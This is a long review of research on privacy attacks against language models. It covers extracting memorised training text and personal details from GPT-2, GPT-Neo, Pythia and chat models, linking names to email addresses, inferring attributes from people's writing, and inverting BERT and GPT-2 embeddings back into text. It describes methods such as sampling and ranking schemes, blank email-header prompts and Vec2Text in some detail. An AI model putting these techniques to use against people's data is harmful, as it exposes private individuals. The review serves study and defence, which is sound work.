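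Because k counts pages, a model may have processed a text many times in training even when k is small. Carlini and colleagues list nine random strings that GPT-2 reproduced although each was on just one page, where it occurred between 10 and 311 times. GPT-2 made about twelve passes through the data, so it processed even the rarest of these strings about 120 times. Ordinary documents can repeat text this way too. A web address typed once in an email may occur dozens of times in an archive, because each reply quotes the messages before it.

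Many models will repeat a sentence on request, which would make any sentence extractable under this definition. The team avoided this loophole by using only very short prompts.

### Generating and ranking the samples

The team generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens with each of three methods.

- **Top-n sampling.** GPT-2 starts from the marker that opens a document and draws each token from the 40 it rates most likely.
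- **Decaying temperature.** GPT-2 starts from the same marker, but the temperature is 10 at first, which makes its choices close to random, and falls to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The openings therefore vary widely, while the lower temperature afterwards lets the model stay on a memorised passage once it has begun one.
- **Internet text.** GPT-2 continues a snippet of five to ten tokens from web pages that the team took from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

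The first method kept producing the same text. Several hundred of its 200,000 samples were copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. The second and third methods make up for this.

The 600,000 samples were too many to check by hand, so the team had to rank them by how likely they were to be memorised. Low perplexity is a sign of memorisation, but most of the false positives among the lowest-perplexity samples were loops, such as "I love you" repeated many times. Once a phrase has occurred several times in a row, GPT-2 gives a high probability to another repeat. Perplexity is an average, so the less predictable first few words have little effect on the score of a long loop.

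A second measure of surprise can identify the loops. The compression program zlib shortens text mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. Suppose a loop and a company's contact details are equally unsurprising to GPT-2. If zlib compresses the loop to 30 bytes and the contact details to 600, the ratio of compressed size to GPT-2's surprise is 20 times higher for the contact details, so they move up the ranking. A smaller version of GPT-2 can also provide the second measure. It too predicts loops and number sequences easily, but it has less capacity to memorise, so a passage that only the largest version predicts well may have been memorised.

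The team used six rankings. One was the perplexity of GPT-2 XL, the largest version, on its own. Three others each compared GPT-2 XL with one alternative: the small version, the medium version or zlib. The fifth compared the perplexity of a sample before and after converting it to lower case, because memorised headlines and error logs often have a fixed pattern of capitals. The last took the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, to catch a memorised passage surrounded by text that wasn't memorised.

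The team combined three sampling methods with six rankings. For each of the 18 combinations, they removed near-duplicates and chose 100 samples from the top 1,000, favouring the highest-ranked. One of four authors then searched the web for an exact match to each of the 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked them all against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised, about a third. The table gives the number confirmed for each combination.

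| Ranking | Top-n | Decaying temperature | Internet text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of GPT-2 XL alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Comparison with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Comparison with lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Different passages found | 191 | 140 | 273 |

The most accurate combination, zlib with internet prompts, was right 67% of the time, but it was not the best for finding private information. zlib is not trained on web text, so it compresses a famous licence no better than an obscure address, and its ranking mostly turned up widely published text. It found only one random string, against 13 for the comparison with small GPT-2 and 10 for the comparison with medium GPT-2. Those models were trained on the same pages as GPT-2 XL and had probably memorised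 much of the common text too, so the rare passages stood out.

### What GPT-2 revealed

News was the largest group of the 604 passages, with 109, followed by log files and error reports, with 79. Another 46 named individuals outside news stories. Contact details appeared in 32, and 16 of these contained details of private individuals rather than businesses. One passage contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

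GPT-2 produced the full contact details of a person who had posted them online for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still count this as a privacy violation, because the model can give out the details in settings unrelated to the project. GPT-2 also reproduced text from pages that their owners had since changed or taken down.

Some outputs combined real details into false statements. In one, GPT-2 described a real murder but attributed it to a victim of an unrelated mass shooting. In another, it began with a pornography producer's memorised biography and went on to describe a fashion model as a pornographic actress. Neither statement was in the training data, so neither meets the definition of memorisation, but the people described might well find them worse than a leaked phone number.

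The 604 passages amount to 0.1% of the 600,000 samples, which Carlini and colleagues call an extremely loose lower bound. They examined only 0.3% of the samples, and a third of those contained memorised text. The unexamined samples mostly ranked lower and probably contained memorised text less often, but very likely contained some. The 0.1% is also a share of GPT-2's output under particular settings, not of the training data it had memorised.

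### How often a text must occur

The team used a single page from GPT-2's training data to test how repetition affects memorisation, without adding any text to that data. The page, on a site for sharing plain text, listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Each link had the same beginning, then a random six-character code and a title. The team gave GPT-2 the common beginning and generated 10,000 continuations.

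GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more. The medium version, with about a quarter as many parameters, reproduced about half of them, and the small version reproduced none. When the team supplied the six-character code and searched more thoroughly for likely continuations, the medium version produced four more links, and the small version produced only one, which had occurred 359 times.

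These links were all 1-eidetic, so repetition within one page can be enough for memorisation. The figure of 33 occurrences comes from a few links in one format, so it is not a general threshold. GPT-2 XL did not reproduce links that occurred 17 times or fewer, but a longer prompt might have recovered those too.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these effects on a much larger scale, using the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a public 825-gigabyte dataset called the Pile. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested roughly 500,000 passages, chosen so that heavily repeated ones were well represented.

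The share of passages that a model completed rose with the model's size, the number of times a passage occurred in the data, and the length of the prompt. All three trends were log-linear. For example, a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points, so doubling the size would add about six. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt.

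To test whether larger models are simply better at predicting text outside their training data, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and those it completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. Its share also grew little with model size.

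The percentages are high because the chosen passages were heavily repeated. In a random sample of the Pile, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of passages when given 950 tokens of context. After allowing for what GPT-2 XL could complete, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the model. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same effects of model size and prompt length in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that longer continuations were harder to reproduce.

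The trends do not hold across model families. Meta trained OPT on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter version completed a smaller share of the passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. Google's T5 learns to restore deleted words, much as BERT does. Its 3-billion-parameter version perfectly restored 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6% of such passages. The tasks differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap gives some reason to expect masked models to recall less text verbatim.

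### Personal details and lucky completions

Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile. They gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and took the most likely continuation. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

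The largest model completed 19.6% of email addresses but only 3% to 5% of phone numbers, and the success rate for phone numbers did not rise consistently with model size. Memorisation may not be the only reason for the difference, because an email address often consists of a person's name and an employer's web domain, both of which may be in the text just before it, whereas a phone number is much harder to guess.

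Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such lucky completions happen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 50-token prompts from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from 5,000 passages added to Wikipedia later. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, and the false-positive rate, set from the later passages, was 1.84%. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and almost zero. The only later passage that the model completed at that length contained older text that was in the training data.

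Subramani and colleagues had no comparison group of addresses from outside the training data, so their 13.6% may include some correct guesses. This matters little to someone whose address the model outputs correctly, but it affects how much of the disclosure can be attributed to the training data.

### From hundreds of passages to gigabytes

The GPT-2 attack had confirmed about 600 memorised passages, while tests with real training prompts suggested that models could complete roughly 1% of their training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes discoverable memorisation, which tests with real training prompts reveal, from extractable memorisation, which an attacker can obtain without having the training data. It concludes that the gap between the two results existed mostly because the earlier team had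 been unable to check enough output.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" replaced manual web searches with an index of the training data. The study prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and counted any run of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the training data. Apart from quotations, news articles shared no run longer than 25 tokens with web text collected before they were written, and the study doubled that figure to set its threshold. For models with unpublished training data, it searched nine terabytes of web text instead.

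Such runs made up 0.135% of the tokens in GPT-2 XL's output and contained 165,628 different 50-token strings. This count is not comparable with the earlier 604, because overlapping strings count separately and a single 100-token passage contains 51 of them. It still indicates far more memorised text than the original study could confirm. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA produced 2.9 million such strings from the same amount of output.

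Generating a billion tokens does not reveal all the text a model has memorised, so Nasr and colleagues estimated the total with the Good–Turing method. This method uses how often earlier strings have recurred to estimate the chance that the next will be new. If a model has output 1,000 memorised strings and 300 of them have occurred only once, there is about a 30% chance that the next memorised string will be new. They estimated a total of at least 692,314 strings for GPT-2. The method tends to underestimate the total when the sample is small. For the largest GPT-Neo, it predicted 3.6 million strings, but the team found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

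"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Under ordinary prompting, 0.02% of its tokens matched existing web text, a lower rate than for any other model tested. The paper then describes an attack that made the model stop behaving like a chat assistant and extracted more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees, the longest over 4,000 characters. It estimates that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte.

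The passages included poems, computer code, explicit material, an exact Bitcoin address and the abstract of a scientific paper. Of the 15,000 outputs the team checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones. The attack worked only on that model, and the team reported it to OpenAI before publishing.

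Chat training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and prompted the chat model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them. A related OpenAI model with much less chat training completed 75%. Testing only the chat model this way would have wrongly suggested that it had memorised very little.

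### Models released since 2025

Google now publishes memorisation rates for its own models. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it prompted its open Gemma 3 models with 50 tokens from each of a large sample of training texts and checked whether they produced the next 50. They reproduced much less training text than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. Near-copies, which differ from the original by up to 10%, were roughly 24 times as common as exact copies. An automatic detector found no personal information in the memorised outputs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on one of Google's commercial model families, also reports falling rates and no detected personal information.

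The fall in memorisation is good evidence of progress, but the absence of personal information is weaker evidence than it looks. *VaultGemma* (2025), the report on a later Gemma model, describes a test of this kind as sampling about a million training texts. If a model memorised one in 10,000 of them, the detector would have only 100 outputs to check, and finding no personal information in those 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The tests also use a fixed prompt length, although longer prompts have revealed more memorisation in other models.

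Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, returned to sampling without a prompt. They studied three models with fully public training data, using the versions from before chat training, and checked every output against that data. The largest, OLMo 3 32B, was trained on about six trillion tokens. Without a prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. The usual attack, prompting with the beginnings of training documents, produced such runs in about 9% of outputs. With everyday sentences as prompts, the rate was below 1% for all the models.

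Most of the long matches were harmless. Of 100 that the researchers inspected from OLMo 3's unprompted output, 72 were code or coding exercises, and the matching text often occurred many times in the training data. But for Comma, a smaller model, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long match to text that occurred only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% when the prompts came from training documents. Text that occurs only once is the most likely to concern a private person, although the study did not count personal details.

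Commercial models are harder for outsiders to study. The GPT-2 rankings require the probability of every token in a sample. Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned no probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. An attacker can still collect text and search the web for it, as Nasr and colleagues did. Barmina and colleagues cite *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models can still regenerate copyrighted books.

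### What sampling leaves unfound

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because each estimate depends on the model, the data and the extraction method. Extracting a text shows that the model memorised it, provided the text is too long to be a lucky guess, but failing to extract it is only weak evidence that the model did not.

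Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how much memorised text GPT-2 reproduces. When Carlini and colleagues prompted it with "3.14159", its most likely continuation gave the first 25 digits of π correctly. With "pi is 3.14159" it gave 799. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorised passages they had found with internet prompts when they reused the same prompt, but it did so for nearly all of them when given all the text that had preceded the passage.

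Some memorised text is too improbable for an attacker to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any of the original prose in a later novel by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to obtain only 12.3% of it word for word. Some of the other memorised passages had probabilities of around 10⁻²¹, so producing one at a thousand attempts a second would take, on average, longer than the age of the universe.

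These results bear on Morris and colleagues' finding that models trained on enough text completed passages from that text no more often than passages they had not seen. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of the supposedly unseen passages may have been in the training data, and that failing to extract text with one method does not rule out extracting it with another.

Sampling is also useless for targeting a particular person, whose phone number might not appear even in months of generated text. Carlini and colleagues deliberately collected whatever GPT-2 produced, and the 16 passages with private people's contact details came up because they were easy to generate and ranked highly. An attacker can target a specific text by prompting the model with the words that precede it in the training data, but someone who has the page up to the phone number will usually have the number as well.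 The main exceptions are people who hold an incomplete copy, such as a document with the number blacked out.

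## Asking a model for a named person's details

A model can memorise an email address without connecting it to its owner. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) distinguishes memorisation from association. By its definitions, a model has memorised a detail if some passage from the training data prompts it to produce that detail as its most likely continuation. The model can associate the detail with its owner if an attacker who has not seen the training data can get the same result with their own prompt, usually one containing the owner's name.

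Suppose a training email contains the words "We have moved, so from Monday please write to Ellen Marsh at", followed by her email address. A model that completes this sentence correctly has memorised the address. If it also correctly completes "the email address of Ellen Marsh is", it has associated the address with her. The GPT-2 sampling attack needed only memorisation, because it was not aimed at a particular person. An attacker who wants one person's details and doesn't have the original text needs the model to have made that association.

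Huang and colleagues tested both in GPT-Neo models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails, and the team collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from those emails. They left out Enron's own addresses, which follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, because a model could work them out from the name. Each model generated 100 tokens in response to a prompt, and the first email address in the output counted as its answer.

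Given the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, the largest model got 285 addresses right, or 8.8%. Given "the email address of", the person's name and "is", it got one right. Only one prompt without original text did noticeably better. It imitated the top of a forwarded message, with a line reading "Original Message" and then the sender's name, and produced 40 correct addresses. A shorter version without the first line produced none. A model that had linked names to addresses should have done about equally well with both, so Huang and colleagues concluded that even these 40 came mainly from memorised sequences. They thought the risk to any particular person was low, but warned that larger models might be worse. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model with 20 billion parameters could predict about 3% of email addresses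 and 1% of phone numbers.

### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Attackers often know more than a person's name but less than the exact original text. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defined three tasks according to what information the attacker has.

- **Extraction.** The attacker has no training text and tries to collect as many of the identifiers in it as possible.
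- **Reconstruction.** The attacker has a sentence from the training data with the identifiers blanked out, such as a report of a killing in a bar that hides the names of both culprits, and tries to restore one of them.
- **Inference.** The attacker has the same sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one. This is a narrower task than attribute inference, because the attacker only has to choose from the list.

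The team fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of health facilities such as dentists' and psychologists' practices. They focused on people's names.

For extraction, Lukas and colleagues generated about four million tokens without a prompt and used software to pick out the names. For reconstruction, they had the model continue the text before the blank to collect 64 candidate names, put each one into the blank, and kept the name that gave the whole sentence the lowest perplexity. This method also uses the text after the blank, which continuation alone ignores. With GPT-2 Large trained on the court cases, it raised the success rate from 5.8% to 18.3%. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large on all three datasets.

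| Training text | Extraction: share of names recovered | Reconstruction: names restored | Inference: right name chosen from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 18.3% | 70.1% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 12.7% | 50.5% |
| Health facility reviews | 13.6% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

Guessing at random from 100 names would be right 1% of the time. With 500 candidates, the attack on the court cases still chose the right name 51% of the time. Reconstruction had often failed only because the right name wasn't among the 64 candidates. When it was, the attack on the Enron emails picked it about 70% of the time.

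These attacks target de-identified text. Someone who had a hospital's notes with the names removed, a list of its patients, and a model trained on the original notes could try to match the names to the notes. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, attackers who knew the names and had the de-identified notes gained almost nothing from a BERT model. The GPT-2 results suggest that this may not hold for fine-tuned autoregressive models, although court cases are probably an easier target than most text because the same names recur in similar sentences.

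Extraction gives the attacker much less certainty. Only 30% of the names that GPT-2 Large generated after training on the court cases were in the training data. The proportion was 50% in the first half-million tokens and fell as the team generated more, so an attacker who wants more names also gets a larger share of false ones.

### Guessed, copied and invented details

A correct-looking answer about a person may not come from anything the model has retained about them. The model may have invented it, guessed it from the person's name, or copied it from the prompt.

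Models readily invent contact details. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B with text such as "to obtain more comprehensive support, please send an email to". In an average run of 5,000 prompts, the model generated 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which only 27 matched addresses in the Enron part of its training data. For phone numbers, the figures were 939 and 15. Counting every string that looks like an email address as a leak would have given a total about 60 times the confirmed number.

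The researchers checked the output against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur both in the original Enron emails and in the Pile's version of them. Very simple prompts still worked well by this stricter standard. The researchers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 blank email headers, in which lines such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" had nothing after them. The model produced an average of 374 different real Enron addresses over three runs, among 4,963 strings that looked like addresses. Prompts with the first twelve words of real training emails produced only slightly more addresses, 413, but raised the number of phone numbers from 76 to 180.

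An attacker using blank headers cannot choose whose address the model outputs, and the chance of recovering an address depends heavily on how often it occurred in the training data. Across all the models and prompts tested, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The recovery rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences, then climbed steeply. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, by contrast, names that occurred twice as often came out about twice as often. An address repeated in an email signature is therefore at much greater risk than one mentioned once.

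Checking an address against the training data shows whether it is real, but not whether the model memorised it or guessed it. Some of the 374 addresses may be correct guesses, since a model that has learned the pattern first.last@enron.com needs only an employee's name. To measure how well guessing works, Huang and colleagues wrote a program that uses only common address patterns, such as first initial plus surname. Given each person's name and the part of the address after the @ sign, the program got 15.8% of addresses right, while the three GPT-Neo models got between 1.0% and 16.6%. With five example addresses from the same organisation, the program reached 46.9% and the best model 37.1%. These high success rates are therefore not evidence that the models disclosed anything an attacker could not have worked out without them.

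However, guessing did not explain the 40 addresses from the forwarded-message prompt. When the team repeated the test with the same number of addresses that were not in the training data, the success rate fell from 1.24% to 0.19%. Ronaghi and colleagues used unseen patients as a control group for the same reason. A very low success rate can therefore reflect a real leak, even when a much higher one is mostly guesswork.

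Answers can also come from the prompt. Lukas and colleagues give the example "Hello [MASK], I like your homepage johndoe.com", where any competent model will fill the blank with "John Doe". They therefore also ran each test on GPT-2 before fine-tuning and excluded every name it could already produce or predict. This removes names that were copied or guessed, as well as famous names from GPT-2's earlier training. But it can hide real disclosures. If the private data revealed a well-known politician's diagnosis, the test would discard the case because the original model could already produce the name.

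### Fine-tuned models and named users

Companies also fine-tune models on customer conversations, which may contain names and contact details. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), the attacker picks one of these customers and tries to recover their city, email address or date of birth. The researchers took medical and legal questions from Reddit, added invented identities, and extended each question into a conversation in which the assistant used the person's details, for example to edit an email to a doctor. No model could have seen these identities before fine-tuning, so the original model's success rate shows how often the details can be guessed.

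Guessing is a particular problem for cities. A model may rate a big city highly for everybody, so Furukawa and Oprea scored each candidate C by how much the person's details raise its probability:

score(C) = log Pr(C | prompt about the person) − log Pr(C | general prompt)

Suppose that after "The city of Ellen Marsh is", the model gives Chicago a probability of 4% and Boise 1%, while after "The city is" it gives them 5% and 0.05%. Her name makes Chicago slightly less likely and Boise twenty times as likely, so ranking cities by this change puts Boise first. The researchers left New York and Los Angeles out of the test because the original model predicted them for nearly every prompt.

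The test used Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, before and after fine-tuning it on the medical conversations. Given only a person's name and 50 guesses, the attack found the right email address for 15.9% of people, compared with 7.9% before fine-tuning. It found the right city for 15.7%, compared with 11.1% before, and the right date of birth for only 0.2%. With five guesses, it found the right email address for 4.6%, compared with 2.5% before fine-tuning. An attacker would still need some way to tell which guess was right.

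Attackers who knew the form of the training data did better than those who had only the name. When the prompt imitated the subject matter and layout of the conversations, without any further facts about the person, the success rate for cities rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.6% before fine-tuning. Using the person's entire conversation with the identifiers removed gave almost the same result, 22.6%. As with the forwarded-message header in the GPT-Neo experiment, a prompt that resembles the training text seems to make a stored detail easier to retrieve.

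The effect of fine-tuning also grew with model size. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning did not raise the success rate for email addresses in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion version and 13.8 in the 14-billion version. The attack also worked on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the researchers fine-tuned it through its public interface, 50 guesses from the name alone found 13.2% of email addresses, up from 5.5%. Huang and colleagues' finding that models are weak at association still broadly holds for a single guess from a bare name, but it is less reassuring when the model is larger, the attacker makes many guesses, or the prompt is in the right format.

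### Prompts in other languages

Tests for memorisation usually prompt a model in the language of the original text. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that had memorised a detail from an English web page would also give it when prompted with a translation. They took 200-token passages from the Pile that came just before a Twitter handle, email address or phone number, and used Google's Gemma 3 to translate them into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The table compares correct answers from GPT-J, whose training data are mostly English, with those from Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model of similar size.

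| Detail (number tested) | GPT-J, English | GPT-J, French | Qwen2.5 7B, English | Qwen2.5 7B, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles (9,005) | 1,020 | 426 | 591 | 479 |
| Email addresses (4,695) | 726 | 121 | 328 | 210 |
| Phone numbers (3,000) | 495 | 18 | 285 | 54 |

GPT-J gave more correct answers than Qwen in English, but Qwen lost far fewer correct answers when the passages were translated. The team searched the web for 200 of the translated passages for each type of detail and found no matches, so the models had probably not seen the translations in training.

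Some of the transfer may be guesswork. A translated page can still contain the person's name and employer, and the details that are hardest to guess, phone numbers, transferred worst. The study did not test details from outside the training data for comparison, which would settle the question. But its other experiment suggests that guessing does not explain all of the transfer. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the passages in English, keeping the general meaning, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many of the handles and email addresses. Paraphrases in other languages produced about a tenth as many. Multilingual models did better with a faithful translation than with a loose English paraphrase, so a passage's exact content seems to affect their output more than its language does.

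All these prompts closely follow the original page, so the experiment tests memorisation rather than association. The experiment matters most to auditors, who could miss much of what a multilingual model would reveal if they tested only one wording in one language.

### Inference from a person's own writing

A model can also disclose facts about people who are not in its training data. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), researchers asked models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. GPT-4 needed only general knowledge to do this, and a check for memorised comments found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

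The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. Staab and colleagues wrote the reference answers by reading the profiles, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers, who could be wrong about the users.

Because the Reddit data are too sensitive to publish, later work often uses SynthPAI, a public set of over 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people. *SPARC* (2026) extends the question to speech transcripts.

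*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) uses SynthPAI to test an attacker who cannot see the text. Some models keep a running numerical summary of what they have read, called a recurrent state. The researchers took under 0.2% of the numbers in a Qwen model's state after the model had processed an author's comments, and estimated the author's age from those numbers alone. The estimate was within five years for 47.7% of the 300 authors, compared with 24.0% when always guessing the median age. The same numbers predicted sex, relationship status and education better than guessing the most common answer.

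## Reading private attributes from BERT and GPT-2 embeddings

Few services would give outsiders a model's recurrent state, but companies routinely send and store embeddings. A model such as BERT produces a list of numbers for every token in a text, and averaging these lists gives one embedding for the whole text. Developers also train dedicated embedding models, which produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A search program can then compare these lists to find the stored notes closest in meaning to a question, even if they share few words with it.

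Many organisations rent a vector database, a service that stores and searches embeddings. The customer keeps the text and sends only the embeddings, and the service returns the positions of the best matches. This looks private because a person cannot read a diagnosis directly from an embedding's 768 numbers.

Suppose a clinic uses BERT to embed a message in which Ellen Marsh describes her symptoms. BERT was trained years before she wrote the message, but someone who runs the database that stores the embedding, or breaks into it, may still learn what the message says. They need only the embedding and a way to embed other texts with the same model.

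### Training a classifier on known text

*Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* (Pan et al., 2020) studies an attack by a service provider that does its job correctly but is curious about its customers' data. The attack has four steps.

1. Choose a question about the hidden text, such as whether it mentions the chest.
2. Collect or generate texts for which the answer is known.
3. Embed these texts with the victim's model and train a classifier to predict the answer from the embedding.
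4. Give the classifier the stranger's embedding.

The researchers tested eight models, including BERT and GPT-2, on four kinds of data: identity numbers, genome sequences, medical descriptions and locations. The knowledge an attacker needs depends on the data. A genome sequence has a fixed format, so an attacker who knows the format can generate as many random sequences as the classifier needs. The classifier then predicts which of the four nucleotides is at a given position, where random guessing is right 25% of the time.

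Medical descriptions have no fixed format, so the attacker looks for a keyword, such as the part of the body affected. With almost no prior knowledge, an attacker could infer the disease site from BERT embeddings with about 75% accuracy. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question is 50% accurate, so the embeddings do leak information, but the result may be a poor basis for conclusions about one patient. If 5% of descriptions mention the chest and the classifier is right 75% of the time whether or not they do, only about 14% of the descriptions it flags will mention the chest.

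Pan's team also stress that the attacker can infer a fact only if it appears in the original description. The follow-up paper *Evaluating Privacy Risks of Deep Learning Based General-Purpose Language Models* lists as a limitation that the attack considered only one sensitive word.

An embedding can also reveal information that the text never states. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) tested whether an attacker could identify a sentence's author from its embedding. The attacker had 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of 100 to 800 authors, and a guess counted as correct if the true author was among the five most likely. With 100 authors, random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. On embeddings from dual encoders, the attack was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods for recognising an author's style and as attacks on other kinds of embedding.

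Song and Raghunathan trace this to the training of dual encoders, which pulls the embeddings of neighbouring sentences together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, so sentences by one author tend to have similar embeddings, even though the model isn't explicitly trained to recognise authors.

### Recovering the words

Song and Raghunathan also tried to recover all the words of a sentence, ignoring their order. They tested this on 100,000 sentences from novels, which they embedded with BERT, a smaller relative called ALBERT, and two dual encoders of their own.

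In one version of the attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and searches for words whose embedding matches the target. On BERT this recovered under 1% of the words, because the model's upper layers represent meaning abstractly and give many different sentences nearly the same embedding. The final embedding still contained details that this direct search could not use, and the attack recovered 49% of the words when the researchers first trained a linear function to convert that embedding back into an average of BERT's initial word embeddings.

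In the other version, the attacker only needs to be able to embed text. The attacker embeds 200,000 other sentences from novels and trains a small network to predict a sentence's words from its embedding. For BERT, 60% of the words the network predicted were correct, and it found 59% of the words in the sentence. When the attacker trained the network on Wikipedia text instead, both figures were still about 55%. Every word counts equally in these scores, including common words like "the", so they may overstate how much private information the attacker learns.

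### Recovering whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan left recovering word order as an open problem. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, describes the next step, the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack of 2023, which trains a decoder to write out the original sentence one token at a time. The decoder makes only one attempt at each sentence. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) found that such a decoder recovered none of their 32-token test passages exactly.

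Their own method, Vec2Text, lets the attacker check and correct each guess. If φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen embedding, the aim is to find the text whose embedding points in the direction closest to e:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e), taken over all texts x

The attacker cannot try every possible text, so one network makes a first guess. The attacker embeds the guess with φ, and a second network proposes a correction based on the guess, its embedding, and the difference between that embedding and e. The attacker embeds the correction and repeats the process. For a Wikipedia sentence about a German painter, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and the fourth matched the sentence exactly.

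Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, an open model, after 50 rounds with several candidate texts kept at each round. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens, though it usually got most of the words in the longer ones. The attacker needs access to the embedding model to re-embed the guesses. In one test, the full method reached 52.0% exact matches, while a version that edited its guesses without re-embedding them reached 4.2%.

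The researchers also tested Vec2Text on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a public set of de-identified intensive-care records, using a version to which Lehman and colleagues had added invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes word for word. Without the correction rounds, it recovered 11% of the names. Guesswork can't explain the 89%, because an attacker couldn't work out the invented names from the rest of the note. Specialised medical terms were harder to recover than names, and errors were often small, such as a surname with a letter or two wrong.

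*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack (2024)* removes the need to query the victim's model. The attacker instead trains a substitute for it on a leaked set of texts and their embeddings. In a case study with 4,000 leaked MIMIC-III documents, each cut to its first sentence, the examples show almost complete recovery of the text, while an attack without the substitute did poorly.

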